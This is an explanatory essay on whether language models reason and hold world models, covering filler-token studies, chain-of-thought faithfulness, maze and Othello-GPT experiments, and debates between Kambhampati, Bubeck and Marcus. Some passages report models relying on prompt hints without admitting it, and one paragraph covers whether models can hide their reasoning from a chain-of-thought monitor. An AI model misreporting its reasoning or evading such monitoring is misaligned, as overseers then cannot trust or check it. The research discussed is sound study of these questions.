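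The model got every answer right with dots, but without them its accuracy fell as the lists grew to twelve items, even though the researchers trained that version for five times as many steps.

However, the model learned to use the dots only when its training also included written solutions whose steps could all be done at the same time. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results, as they usually do when people solve problems. Dots also can't replace words in every problem, because a transformer with dots can still solve only problems in TC⁰. When a model writes "4" for the ball's position, that result goes back in at the first layer and the next pass can build on it. A dot goes back in too, but it doesn't pass on the ball's position because it is the same wherever the ball is.

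The commercial models that researchers had tested by 2024, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did not benefit from dots. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that much larger models do. One of their questions, simplified, is "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?", where "ab" and "da" are variables. The model has to work out that da is 81 before it can reach the answer, 164. Adding dots raised accuracy on such questions from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights, and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Neither model had special training, though the prompts included five examples with filler. The benefit was much smaller on some other tasks, and another large model, Qwen 3 480B, did not benefit on addition.

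Brauer and colleagues also tested whether DeepSeek V3 was using its activations at the dots. They replaced those activations with ones from a question that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. This changed the model's answer in about 35% of 409 pairs of questions. The model gave the other question's answer in only 6% of pairs, but that answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. So the activations at the dots affect the answer, but the model doesn't rely on them alone.

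Writing can therefore help a model even when the text is meaningless, but the content may still matter when the model writes out real steps. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 uses dots and written steps differently. With dots, the intermediate values appear in the same order across layers as when the model answers immediately, but they are spread over more positions. With written steps, each value appears just before the model writes it down.

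### Which steps change the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in ordinary chains of thought. They treated each sentence as a step and changed its numbers by up to 3 in either direction. They then stopped the model at that point, added the words "The final result is", and measured how much the change had affected the probability of the model's original final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too:

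score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose a step repeats a result that the model has already written. If the earlier steps are intact, altering the repetition might lower the probability of the original answer only from 0.99 to 0.98. If the earlier steps are altered, the repetition is the only correct copy, and altering it too might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.01 + 0.40) = 0.205. An experimenter who only tested the repetition with the earlier steps intact would conclude that the model hardly uses it.

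Zhao and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less. They tested eleven open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights, and a revised version of the paper includes models from 2026. On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, about 30% of steps were decorative for Nemotron3-Super, 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most decorative steps were calculations, but in some the model appeared to be checking its work.

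"Decorative" is too strong a word for steps that score low on this test. The model has to answer immediately after each step, so a step that matters only through later steps can score close to zero. Suppose a model is tracking a ball through thirty swaps and has just written that the ball is at position 3 after the first one. If it has to answer now, its answer will probably be little better than a guess, whether we leave the "3" alone or change it to "2". Yet every later position may depend on that number. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of the ways a step affects the answer. They also report that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect if the method undervalues early ones.

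Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps also had little effect on accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the remaining text may still contain the results of the deleted steps, so the small effect of deleting low-scoring steps doesn't show that the model never needed them.

A further experiment avoids this problem. After Zhao and colleagues trained Nemotron3-Nano on 300 shortened chains of thought, it still solved 88% of MATH problems but used 488 tokens instead of 732. So at least a third of what it used to write was unnecessary after this training. This is less surprising if the problems were easy for the model. It may have written out steps it didn't need because it was trained to, as a student may write out the working for a sum she can do in her head.

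### Does the meaning matter?

To find out whether a model uses what a step means, we can edit the step and check whether the new answer is the one the edited text implies. In our example, we could change the first "3" to "2" and let the model continue. If it follows the ball from cup 2, it will finish at cup 4 instead of cup 5. If it still answers "cup 5", it has either ignored the edit or recomputed the position. If it answers "cup 1", the edit has changed the answer, but not in the way its meaning predicts.

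Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, cite several studies in which models disregarded details of their own text. They also explain how a model could depend on every word it writes without using the words as we would. Their example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program works out each number from all the earlier ones:

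42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

Now suppose the program adds 10 to every number when it writes it down and subtracts 10 when it reads it back. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and reports the correct answer, 42. The written numbers are mathematically wrong, but the program needs all of them to get the answer.

Editing a written number could reveal the code. If we change 15 to 16 before the program calculates the last number, it will read 6 instead of 5 and report 14 + 6 + 4 + 6 + 14 = 44. Someone who took the written numbers at face value and applied the same formula would expect 1,024. The written numbers do stand for something, because what a state stands for depends partly on how the next step responds to it, but not for what a reader would assume. So a model can use the meaning its text has in the model's own code without using the meaning it has in ordinary English. Levy and colleagues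 suspect that real models use more intricate codes than this one, but their example shows only that such a code is possible.

The best-known evidence that ordinary meaning is unnecessary comes from a maze experiment by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025). They trained models to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, using examples solved by a search algorithm called A*. At each step, A* explores the square with the lowest total of the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance from there to the goal. Some training examples included a record of every square A* had considered. Because the rules of A* are exact, a program could check whether the trained models' own records were valid.

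The researchers then trained other models on records that belonged to different mazes. The table gives the results for one kind of maze.

| Text before the solution in training | Mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| Record of the search in the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Record of the search in a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

On a second, more cave-like kind of maze, the models trained on the wrong records solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the models trained on correct records. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions then raised the 56.2% to 89.1%, but the proportion of those solutions that came with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

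This shows that text can greatly improve a model's answers without being relevant to the problem. The model trained on irrelevant records may use them much as other models use dots. But the experiment doesn't show that a model trained on the right records ignores what they mean, because the two models may have learned to solve mazes in different ways. To find out, researchers would have to edit the records of a model trained on the right ones and see whether its path changed to match. The validity test is also strict, since one wrong entry makes a whole record invalid even if the model used the rest correctly.

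These models had only about 380 million weights and were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results from training an existing 8-billion-weight language model on the same task. But large chatbots learn from human writing, in which later sentences usually depend on what earlier ones mean. Using the meaning of their own text should therefore help them more than it would help a model trained on records of the wrong mazes, where the meaning could only mislead it.

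### Mumbling, or reasoning like a person?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who also worked on the maze experiments, thinks researchers should stop calling this text reasoning. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the name encourages people to trust the text without good reason. Developers usually reward a model for its final answer, not for valid steps. In a study by the same group, people who could not check an answer were more likely to accept a wrong one if they saw the model's steps or a summary of them.

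The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues say that their objection is to treating the text as something users can interpret, and that it does not apply to research on how the text helps the model. They suggest, tentatively, that the text is a learned addition to the prompt. For a task T, the model writes an addition A such that

P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T)

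The formula doesn't require A to make sense to a reader, but A could, since a valid proof followed by its conclusion would also fit. The formula describes the benefit of writing but not its source.

Kambhampati's hypothesis of "approximate retrieval" goes further. He told Quanta Magazine that a model's text works like words you mumble to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, but their exact wording hardly matters. This could explain why irrelevant text sometimes works and why models often write more than they need. The hypothesis is much less plausible for a problem like the cups, because once the model relies on the last position it wrote, a single wrong digit makes it lose track of the ball.

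Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view. He told Quanta Magazine that the model which solved the unit distance problem was "reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of the company's models. Even the original text would show only what the model wrote, not whether the model used it. Researchers would have to test that by changing some of the steps and seeing what happened, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models.

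The theory of serial computation supports Bubeck better than the released summary does. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out in one pass, some intermediate results have to go back into the model through the tokens it writes. Those tokens have to vary with the results, or the next pass couldn't build on them. A long and original proof may well be a problem of this kind, although nobody has shown that the unit distance problem is. This argument supports the claim that particular words matter on hard problems, but it doesn't show whether the model uses them with their ordinary meaning.

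There is some evidence that models use the reasoning they write down. According to Brauer and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task requires a chain of thought, models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone monitoring that chain of thought, unless they get significant help. If models could easily switch to a private code, hiding what they are doing should be easier.

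A model can write a long chain of thought even when the problem doesn't need one. Kambhampati and colleagues took a model trained on complicated mazes and tested it on an empty grid, where the path is obvious. It often wrote an extremely long chain of thought and failed to find the path, in many cases because it reached its length limit.

Zhao and colleagues' results on low-scoring steps fit both views, because a model can leave much of its text unused on easy problems and still depend on it for hard ones. Their study and Brauer and colleagues' both used open models far larger than those in the maze experiments, so the evidence for scepticism about written steps no longer comes only from small or specially trained models. But every researcher who spoke to Quanta Magazine accepted that negative findings, especially those about smaller open models, might not apply to the latest commercial ones.

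### An unfaithful report does not rule out reasoning

Much of this research provides strong evidence that chains of thought are often *unfaithful*, meaning that they don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. People sometimes conclude from it that models do not reason, but that is a different claim. Brauer and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which models often relied on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. The models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time in some settings, but much more often in others. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds was also unfaithful, though the model wrote it after giving the answer.

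Whether a system reasons is a separate question from whether it describes its reasoning accurately. A mathematician may discover a theorem by noticing an analogy and then publish a proof that doesn't mention it. The proof is an unfaithful account of how she found the theorem, but she certainly reasoned. In the experiments with equations, DeepSeek V3's dots don't show how it got its answer, yet the model computes the intermediate value and uses it. The uninformative dots are therefore not grounds for denying that this is reasoning, though there may be other grounds.

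Inferring reasoning from a faithful report is just as wrong. Block's lookup machine could print "I found this reply in a list" before each reply, and the report would be accurate even though the machine wasn't reasoning.

Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard, whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add only one word each time. The person would write down what they needed next, perhaps in abbreviations only they understood, and leave out most of the calculations they did in their head. They would need the board to continue, but it would be a poor record of their thoughts. In the same way, text can be essential to a process without describing it. The analogy works well for the position of the ball, which the model can write as a single digit, but less well for dots, since a row of dots wouldn't help the person at all.

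How much unfaithfulness matters depends on how we define reasoning. It matters a great deal if the written steps themselves count as the reasoning. Kempt and Lavie's account of "simulated reasoning", for example, requires a model to use its earlier steps to reach later ones, and a model that didn't use what it had written would not meet that requirement in its text. Millière and Buckner draw a similar contrast with a person writing a proof, for whom each written step is a key part of the input to the next. But if reasoning can consist of steps between activations, a model could reason without using anything it writes.

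## What "world model" should mean

To follow a ball through a series of swaps, a model has to keep track of where the ball is, either in writing or in its activations. Some researchers would call this record a small *world model*. The idea is older than language models. According to Quanta Magazine, Kenneth Craik thought the power to "parallel or model external events" was fundamental to both brains and calculating machines. In the late 1960s, a program called SHRDLU used a handmade model of blocks on a table to answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. But handmade models failed in more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model".

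Researchers now ask whether neural networks build such models for themselves, and they often disagree because they are asking for different things.

### Four requirements

Here are four common definitions, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- **A structure that mirrors part of the world and affects behaviour.** This is the minimal definition that Millière and Buckner adapt from Yildirim and Paul (2023). Relations among the system's internal states have to match relations among the things they stand for, as the order of stations on an underground map matches their order along the line. The system's success also has to depend on the match.
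- **A coherent model of a whole domain.** The system also has to respect the constraints that hold across the domain. If two routes lead to the same street corner, it has to treat them as leading to one corner.
- **A model that can be run forward.** Given a state s and a possible action a, the system can work out the next state, s′ = T(s, a). It can then apply T again to see where a series of actions would lead, and choose the best series without trying any of them.
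- **An explicit model that can be updated.** The system keeps a stable record of particular things and their properties, and changes it as the world changes.

The third definition comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by predicting the effects of its actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, place Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous agents in this tradition. They point out that designers of such systems decide in advance where the world model goes, so nobody has to search for it. Researchers studying a language model have to find out whether it has one.

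The order is only rough. A database of addresses is explicit and easy to update, but it can't simulate what happens next. A neural network might simulate a moving car well even if nobody can find where it stores the car's position.

### A formal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted a testable version of the minimal definition. They split a network's calculation in two at some layer and give each part of the situation a symbol. Their main example is a network that Radford and colleagues (2017) trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its units turned out to indicate whether a review was positive or negative.

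| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | The reviewers and their feelings |
| α | The process that turns the world into data | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| X | The data | The text of a review |
| f₁ | The network's earlier calculations | Everything up to the chosen activations |
| Z | The activations | The values of all the units |
| f₂ | The network's later calculations | Everything after the chosen activations |
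| Y | The output | A prediction of the next character |
| M | The world model | The writer's sentiment |
| φ₁ | A direct way to get from the world to M | A person judging the sentiment |
| g | A way to get from the activations to M | Reading the value of one unit |

The activations contain a world model if, for every state w of the world,

φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

On the left, we get M directly from the world. On the right, the world produces data, the network processes it, and we read M off the activations. The two results must be at least approximately the same.

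Both φ₁ and g also have to be simple. Otherwise we could choose any g, however complicated, and define φ₁ as whatever makes the equation true. Every network would then contain a world model, for much the same reason that unrestricted maps let every network match every algorithm. A simple g might be a linear function or the value of a single unit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg often have to settle for requiring that φ₁ be "something a person can understand", a standard they admit is vague.

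They then define three further conditions, which exclude less interesting cases:

- **Learned.** No simple function h of the data satisfies h(x) = g(f₁(x)).
- **Emergent.** No simple function h of the output satisfies h(f₂(z)) = g(z).
- **Causal.** There is some aspect of the output, a(y), that we can predict from the world model alone, so that a(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)) for some function φ₂. This aspect has to vary, since anyone can predict something that never changes.

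The word "learned" needs the most explanation. In a large body of text, "Paris" occurs near "France" much as "Rome" occurs near "Italy". If we count how often words occur near each other, a simple linear compression of the counts is enough to capture the relation between countries and capitals, as well as distinctions such as gender. If we gave these counts to a network and found the same relations in its activations, we would know nothing new about the network, because the relations were already in its input. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore think more work is needed to show that the linear maps of the world that Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found in language models are learned.

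This condition excludes more than its name suggests. Suppose a model receives each city's name as a single token. A linear function can give every token its own value, so it can act as a table of each city's latitude and longitude. The model's map would then fail the condition, even though the model could only have learned the coordinates in training. The condition tests whether the network *computes* something from its input that a simple function could not.

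The second condition is there because some tasks force a network to represent the thing in question. If Radford and colleagues had trained their network to classify reviews as positive or negative, a representation of sentiment just before the output would have been unsurprising. Finding one is more interesting in a network trained only to predict the next character.

The third condition excludes information that the network doesn't use, like the unit z1 in the small network that chose between "is" and "are". Radford and colleagues tested whether their network used its sentiment unit by fixing the unit's value while the network generated text. The network wrote negative reviews when the value was 0 and positive ones when it was 1. The unit therefore predicts the output's sentiment but not its exact characters. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would call a model that determined the whole output "causally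 complete", and they doubt that anyone will find one in ChatGPT. They note that a later paper questioned how much the sentiment unit contributes to prediction, though they consider that paper's results unclear.

The definition deliberately leaves out actions and planning, and perfect performance is not enough to prove that a system has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not credit a table of all possible games of noughts and crosses with a model of the game, just as Block would not credit his lookup machine with intelligence.

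### A network that learned Othello

The best-known test case is a network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a two-player game played by placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C4". They didn't tell it the rules, or even that there was a board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

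To check whether the network had memorised games, they trained it again without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for a representation of the board. For the version trained on random games, a non-linear probe identified the state of a square (black, white or empty) with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Linear probes never had an error rate below 20%.

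Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the linear probes had failed because they were looking for black and white discs, while the network records discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for these categories was right 99.6% of the time at the best layer. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe has to combine its category with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Labels that seem natural to people can therefore hide a representation that is easy to read with other labels.

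Neither result shows that the network uses its internal board, so both groups edited that board. Suppose it is Black's turn, with a black disc on D4, a white disc on E4 and nothing on F4. Black can play F4 and trap the disc on E4. If we change the network's internal state for E4 from white to black, F4 no longer traps anything in that row. But if E5 is white and E3 and E6 are empty, the edit makes E6 a legal move along that column, because Black can now trap the disc on E5. A network that works out legal moves from its internal board should drop F4 and add E6, even though the list of moves it has read has not changed.

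Othello-GPT usually does this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took the network's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. Measured against the edited boards, the network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors, and its predictions after the edits averaged 0.12. On boards that could never occur in a real game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, and the network can't have memorised what to do in those positions.

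Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They could also remove a disc from the board by adding the "empty" direction, with an average of only 0.02 errors.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They report that the models learned very similar features, and that these could be matched to the board without labelled examples with up to 99% accuracy. This makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident of one network. But they trained these models on Othello moves too, so the result doesn't show what models learn about the world from ordinary text.

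Othello-GPT meets the minimal definition and most of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions. The disc colours are *learned*, because they depend on a long history of captures that no linear function of the moves could track. Whether a square is empty does not count as learned, because a simple function can check the list of moves for that square. The board is *emergent*, because the model only has to distinguish legal from illegal moves, and many different boards allow the same moves. The edits show that it is *causal*.

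### Many local rules

The board does not explain everything the network does. If the network always worked out the board first and the legal moves second, the board should be readable in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, halfway through a game, the legal moves are often correct in an earlier layer than the board. This happens more often as the game goes on. The result was similar when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make each move legal.

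Late in the game there are few empty squares, and a larger share of them are legal moves, so a shortcut such as "this square is empty and has discs around it" may be enough to predict them. But editing the network's representation of the board in the second half of the game still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. The network therefore still uses that representation, and seems to use the shortcut as well.

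Other researchers studied how the network works out the state of the board. According to Millière and Buckner, they found a "bag of heuristics", as in the study of arithmetic, rather than a single, compact procedure. Each heuristic is a rule for a small part of the board, which might be "if someone has just played A4, B4 was yours and C4 is mine, then B4 is now mine". Some of the rules conflict, but the network adds up the outputs of many of them, and its answer is nearly always right. This evidence doesn't rule out a compact procedure working alongside the rules.

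This finding shows how Othello-GPT produces its internal board, which it does with local rules. It doesn't refute the claim that the network has a world model, though people sometimes present it that way, because the board is still there and editing it still changes the moves.

It isn't even clear that the rules count against coherence. A program would normally replay the game, updating the board after every move. As Nanda and colleagues point out, a transformer with eight layers can't do that for a game of up to sixty moves, so it has to process many moves at once. If it has a separate copy of the same rule for every line of squares, an observer will find many local rules, but together they may be equivalent to the rule in the instruction book. We would have better evidence of incoherence if the network treated the same position differently depending on how the players had reached it.

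### Two routes to the same corner

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests for this kind of incoherence. They trained transformers on routes through New York City, written as lists of turns. One learned from shortest paths and another from random walks. They then gave the transformers pairs of starting points and destinations that had not appeared in training.

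Checking whether the next turn is possible is a surprisingly weak test. In a city where drivers could turn left, turn right or go straight on at every corner, a network with no map at all would pass. Vafa and colleagues instead rely on a result in the theory of computation, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. If C(r) is the set of all continuations that are possible after a route r, then two routes r and r′ lead to the same state if and only if

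C(r) = C(r′)

Suppose two taxis going to the same destination arrive at the same corner, one from the north and the other from the west. If "left, right, straight on" is possible for one taxi, it is possible for the other. A network that allows it for only one of them treats the corner as two different places. If the taxis are at different corners, some sequence of turns should be possible for only one of them, and the network should allow it only for that taxi.

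The network trained on random walks scored 100% on pairs of routes to the same place when the test compared only the next turn, but 50% when it compared longer continuations. In half the pairs, the network's predictions of where the taxi could go from that place differed depending on the route taken to reach it.

That mattered when the researchers forced a taxi to make a detour. The networks had been good at giving directions, but according to IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?*, they failed after the detour. A driver with a coherent map would work out a new route from wherever the detour ended, but a network that has learned which turns usually follow which may never have been trained on anything like the route it is now on.

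Vafa and colleagues also tested both versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed, and it played near-perfect games even when the researchers replaced its chosen moves with other legal ones. The version trained on championship games failed as soon as they did this. IBM's explanation is that random games cover many more situations, including those that follow bad moves. This is plausible, but the random-game version also trained on almost 180 times as many games, which may explain some of the difference.

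Millière and Buckner cite the study as evidence that Othello-GPT lacks a globally coherent model, but that is true only of the championship version. Communications of the ACM's *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn't Have a Coherent Understanding of the World* says that even the best-performing models don't form a true model of the world and its rules. The study's Othello result is a counterexample, at least for one small world.

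The tests are also strict. A pair of routes counts as a failure if the network gets a single long continuation wrong, and few taxi drivers would meet that standard, since few know every one-way street. Because the tests are purely behavioural, a huge table of routes would get a perfect score, though Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count it as a model. The random version of Othello-GPT may therefore behave coherently even if it has no compact procedure inside, so we have to specify whether we mean coherence in behaviour or in mechanism.

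### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In 2025 Vafa and co-authors reported a similar gap in physics. A network they trained on orbits predicted trajectories accurately, but its predictions did not yield Newton's law of gravitation.

Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits very well without using the concept of force, and astronomers had them for decades before Newton explained why they hold. Someone who knew only Kepler's laws could predict where Mars will be next year, but not the path of a spacecraft pulled by both the Earth and the Moon. The network might have learned something like Kepler's laws, or a patchwork of even less general rules.

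Whether such a network has a world model depends on what the model has to include. Reading the planet's position and velocity from the activations might satisfy someone who asks only for the current *state*, but it would be weak evidence even by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's modest standards. The network's input is a list of past positions, and velocity is roughly the difference between the last two, so a simple function of the data would give the same result. A theorem by Takens, which they cite, shows how general the problem is. For a system described by n numbers, 2n + 1 successive measurements of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole system. Finding the system's state inside the network may therefore show only that the network kept the information in its input.

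A stricter definition requires a model to have learned the *law* that governs changes of state, and the orbit result is evidence against models having learned it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) go further in *Beyond World Models*, arguing that a system could track states and predict how they change without understanding them as people do. For example, a system might check every step of a mathematical proof without grasping the idea behind it.

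One of Gupta and Pruthi's reviewers objected that this follows only because they define states so narrowly. A world model that could include the concept of a prime number, the reviewer argued, might capture the missing understanding. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if states can include anything, nothing could show that a system's understanding goes beyond its world model, so the claim that world models explain understanding can't be tested. Their worry is reasonable, but researchers can avoid the problem without excluding abstract concepts if they specify the states before running the experiment, as they did with the squares of the Othello board.

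### Marcus's explicit models

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses a more demanding definition in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, where world models are "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of things in some part of the world. A video game's record of where each character is and what they are carrying would qualify, as would an ant's running record of its own position, which lets it walk straight home after foraging. According to Marketplace (2025), Marcus thinks people should program some of the world's rules into AI systems.

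Marcus argues that language models have nothing of this kind. Nobody can point to where a language model stores all its information about a person, or to the procedure that updates it. He thinks this explains why ChatGPT might describe the American actor Harry Shearer as British one day and American the next. A system that consulted a single record would give the same answer each time.

Marcus's main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, then moved a queen over a knight in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which write a chain of thought, and got o3 to make illegal moves after as few as four moves. Marcus argues that models can imitate common openings but fail later in the game, when there are too many possible positions to memorise, because they have no representation of the board.

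These games show that the systems did not reliably follow the rules, but not why. A system that makes an illegal move might have no representation of the board, have one with a piece in the wrong place, or have a correct one and fail to use it. Researchers would have to look inside the systems to tell which, as they did with Othello-GPT. The games also date from around mid-2025, so they are poor evidence about the much more capable systems of late 2026.

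Marcus also underestimates what networks can learn without explicit models. He concedes that Othello is the one solid case he has seen of a network that maintains a full model of even modest complexity. But nobody programmed a board into Othello-GPT, and the version trained on random games made an illegal move only once in ten thousand. Li, Hopkins and colleagues cite a similar study by Toshniwal and colleagues (2021), in which language models trained on lists of chess moves learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy and appeared to track the board. So if ChatGPT makes illegal moves, the reason can't simply be that a network has to be given a board.

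The word "explicit" causes some of the trouble because it can mean two things. It could mean that an engineer can open the system and read the record, but then the ant doesn't qualify, since its record is in its neurons. It could also mean that the record is stable and each part can be changed separately, regardless of who wrote it or in what format. By the second definition, Othello-GPT comes closer to having an explicit record than Marcus allows, because researchers can identify the direction that represents each square and change one disc without disturbing the rest.

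Othello-GPT's representation of the board may still lack persistence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the represented board for one prediction at a time, and didn't report whether an edited disc kept its new colour as the game continued. A chess program would keep such a change because it stores the board and updates it after each move. Othello-GPT reads the whole list of moves for each prediction and may work out much of the board afresh.

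### Yes and no about the same network

The two versions of Othello-GPT show how much the answer depends on the definition.

| Definition of a world model | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the board and affects the moves | Yes | Probably, but probes read its board less accurately |
| Makes the network behave coherently | Yes | No |
| Works by one compact procedure | Apparently not | Unknown |
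| Can be run forward to plan | No evidence | No evidence |
| Explicit, stable and updatable | In part | In part, at most |

Neither network had to plan, because Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained them to continue games, not to win them. Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that Othello-GPT plays out future moves internally. One person might say that the network trained on random games has a world model, because changing its internal representation of the board changes its moves. Another might say that it has none, because it can't simulate a move and examine the result. Both could be right, and if they replaced "world model" with what they meant by it, they might find that they agreed about every experiment so far.

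Other disagreements would survive, because the parties expect different results:

- If a network has a coherent model, it should cope with a legal move that no sensible player would make. If it has only learned what usually follows what, it should start to make illegal moves. This is how Vafa and colleagues distinguished the two versions.
- If a network can run its model forward, its activations should contain boards that have not occurred yet, and editing one of these imagined boards should change the move it chooses now. Finding only the current board would count against this.
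- If a network keeps a persistent record, a disc that researchers change should stay changed on later turns. If it works out the board afresh from the list of moves, the disc should go back to its old colour.
- If a network has learned the law that governs a system, it should make good predictions when conditions change, for example when a second star joins the first. A network that has only learned the shapes of common orbits should not.

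For a chatbot, we also have to specify which part of the world we mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a *local* world model as one that works only for some states of the world. Their example is a language model that an earlier group had tuned on descriptions of actions in one restricted setting. It tracked the results of those actions, but nobody had shown that its internal record had any effect when the text was about something else. They suspect that local models are the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems. If so, a chatbot could have a world model of who is holding the key in a story but not of a chessboard, and whether it has "a world model" would have no single answer even if everyone agreed on a definition.

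## Telling a principled restriction from an evasive one

Suppose a critic agrees that Othello-GPT represents the board internally and uses that representation to choose moves, but says this isn't a world model because the network can't plan with it. The critic may have noticed an important ability that the network lacks, or may have chosen the requirement because the network fails it. We can have the same doubt about an enthusiast who picks a definition that almost any network would meet. Before judging either definition, we should check whether the two sides disagree about the network itself or only about what to call a world model.

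### Banning the word

The philosopher William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree about how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what the phrase means.

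David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a way to find out whether a dispute is like this:

1. Ban the contested word, and any synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of what they were arguing about. Roughly, it is part of the argument if agreeing on it, either way, would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question too.
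3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute isn't wholly verbal. If there isn't, it is, with one exception.

To adapt Chalmers's examples, people arguing about a man on trial can still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim after we ban the word "murderer". But if we ban "planet" from an argument about Pluto, it is hard to find anything left to disagree about.

The exception arises when the language has no other words for the disagreement. If English had only one moral term, "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks such cases are rare and involve only especially basic concepts. Suppose a critic says that a state drives a model's output but that the model doesn't use it as a representation, and the critic can't say what use would add. The critic could claim that this is one of the rare cases, because a state's being *about* something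 is a basic fact that nobody can put in other terms. But an enthusiast could make the same claim and insist that the state *is* about something, so the claim doesn't favour either side.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. Two people can disagree about a sentence because they disagree about the facts, while another two disagree about the same sentence only because they use a word differently. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, since philosophers usually choose their words carefully. Millière and Buckner's suspicion that much of the debate about reasoning is verbal therefore has to be checked case by case.

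### One exchange about reasoning

Sébastien Bubeck says that the OpenAI model which solved the unit distance problem reasoned as a human would. Subbarao Kambhampati says that such models do something closer to pattern matching. Quanta Magazine interviewed them separately, but we can treat their remarks as an exchange and ban "reasoning", "thinking" and "chain of thought". That leaves several sentences to compare:

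- *The model solved the problem.* Both accept this.
- *The text the model writes before its answer shows how it reaches the answer.* Bubeck seems to accept this, since he invited people to go and look at the text. Kambhampati rejects it. He thinks that, given how developers train these models, describing a solution step by step would be much harder for them than guessing it.
- *The model has learned general procedures.* Kambhampati thinks that models mostly haven't, and that they stitch together pieces from an ever larger stock of examples. Bubeck's comparison with people suggests that he disagrees, though he didn't put it this way.
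- *New models no longer collapse on puzzles like Apple's.* Bubeck says they don't. Kambhampati thinks developers have only moved the limit further away.

So the dispute is partly about facts, and researchers could test the last sentence by giving new models longer puzzles.

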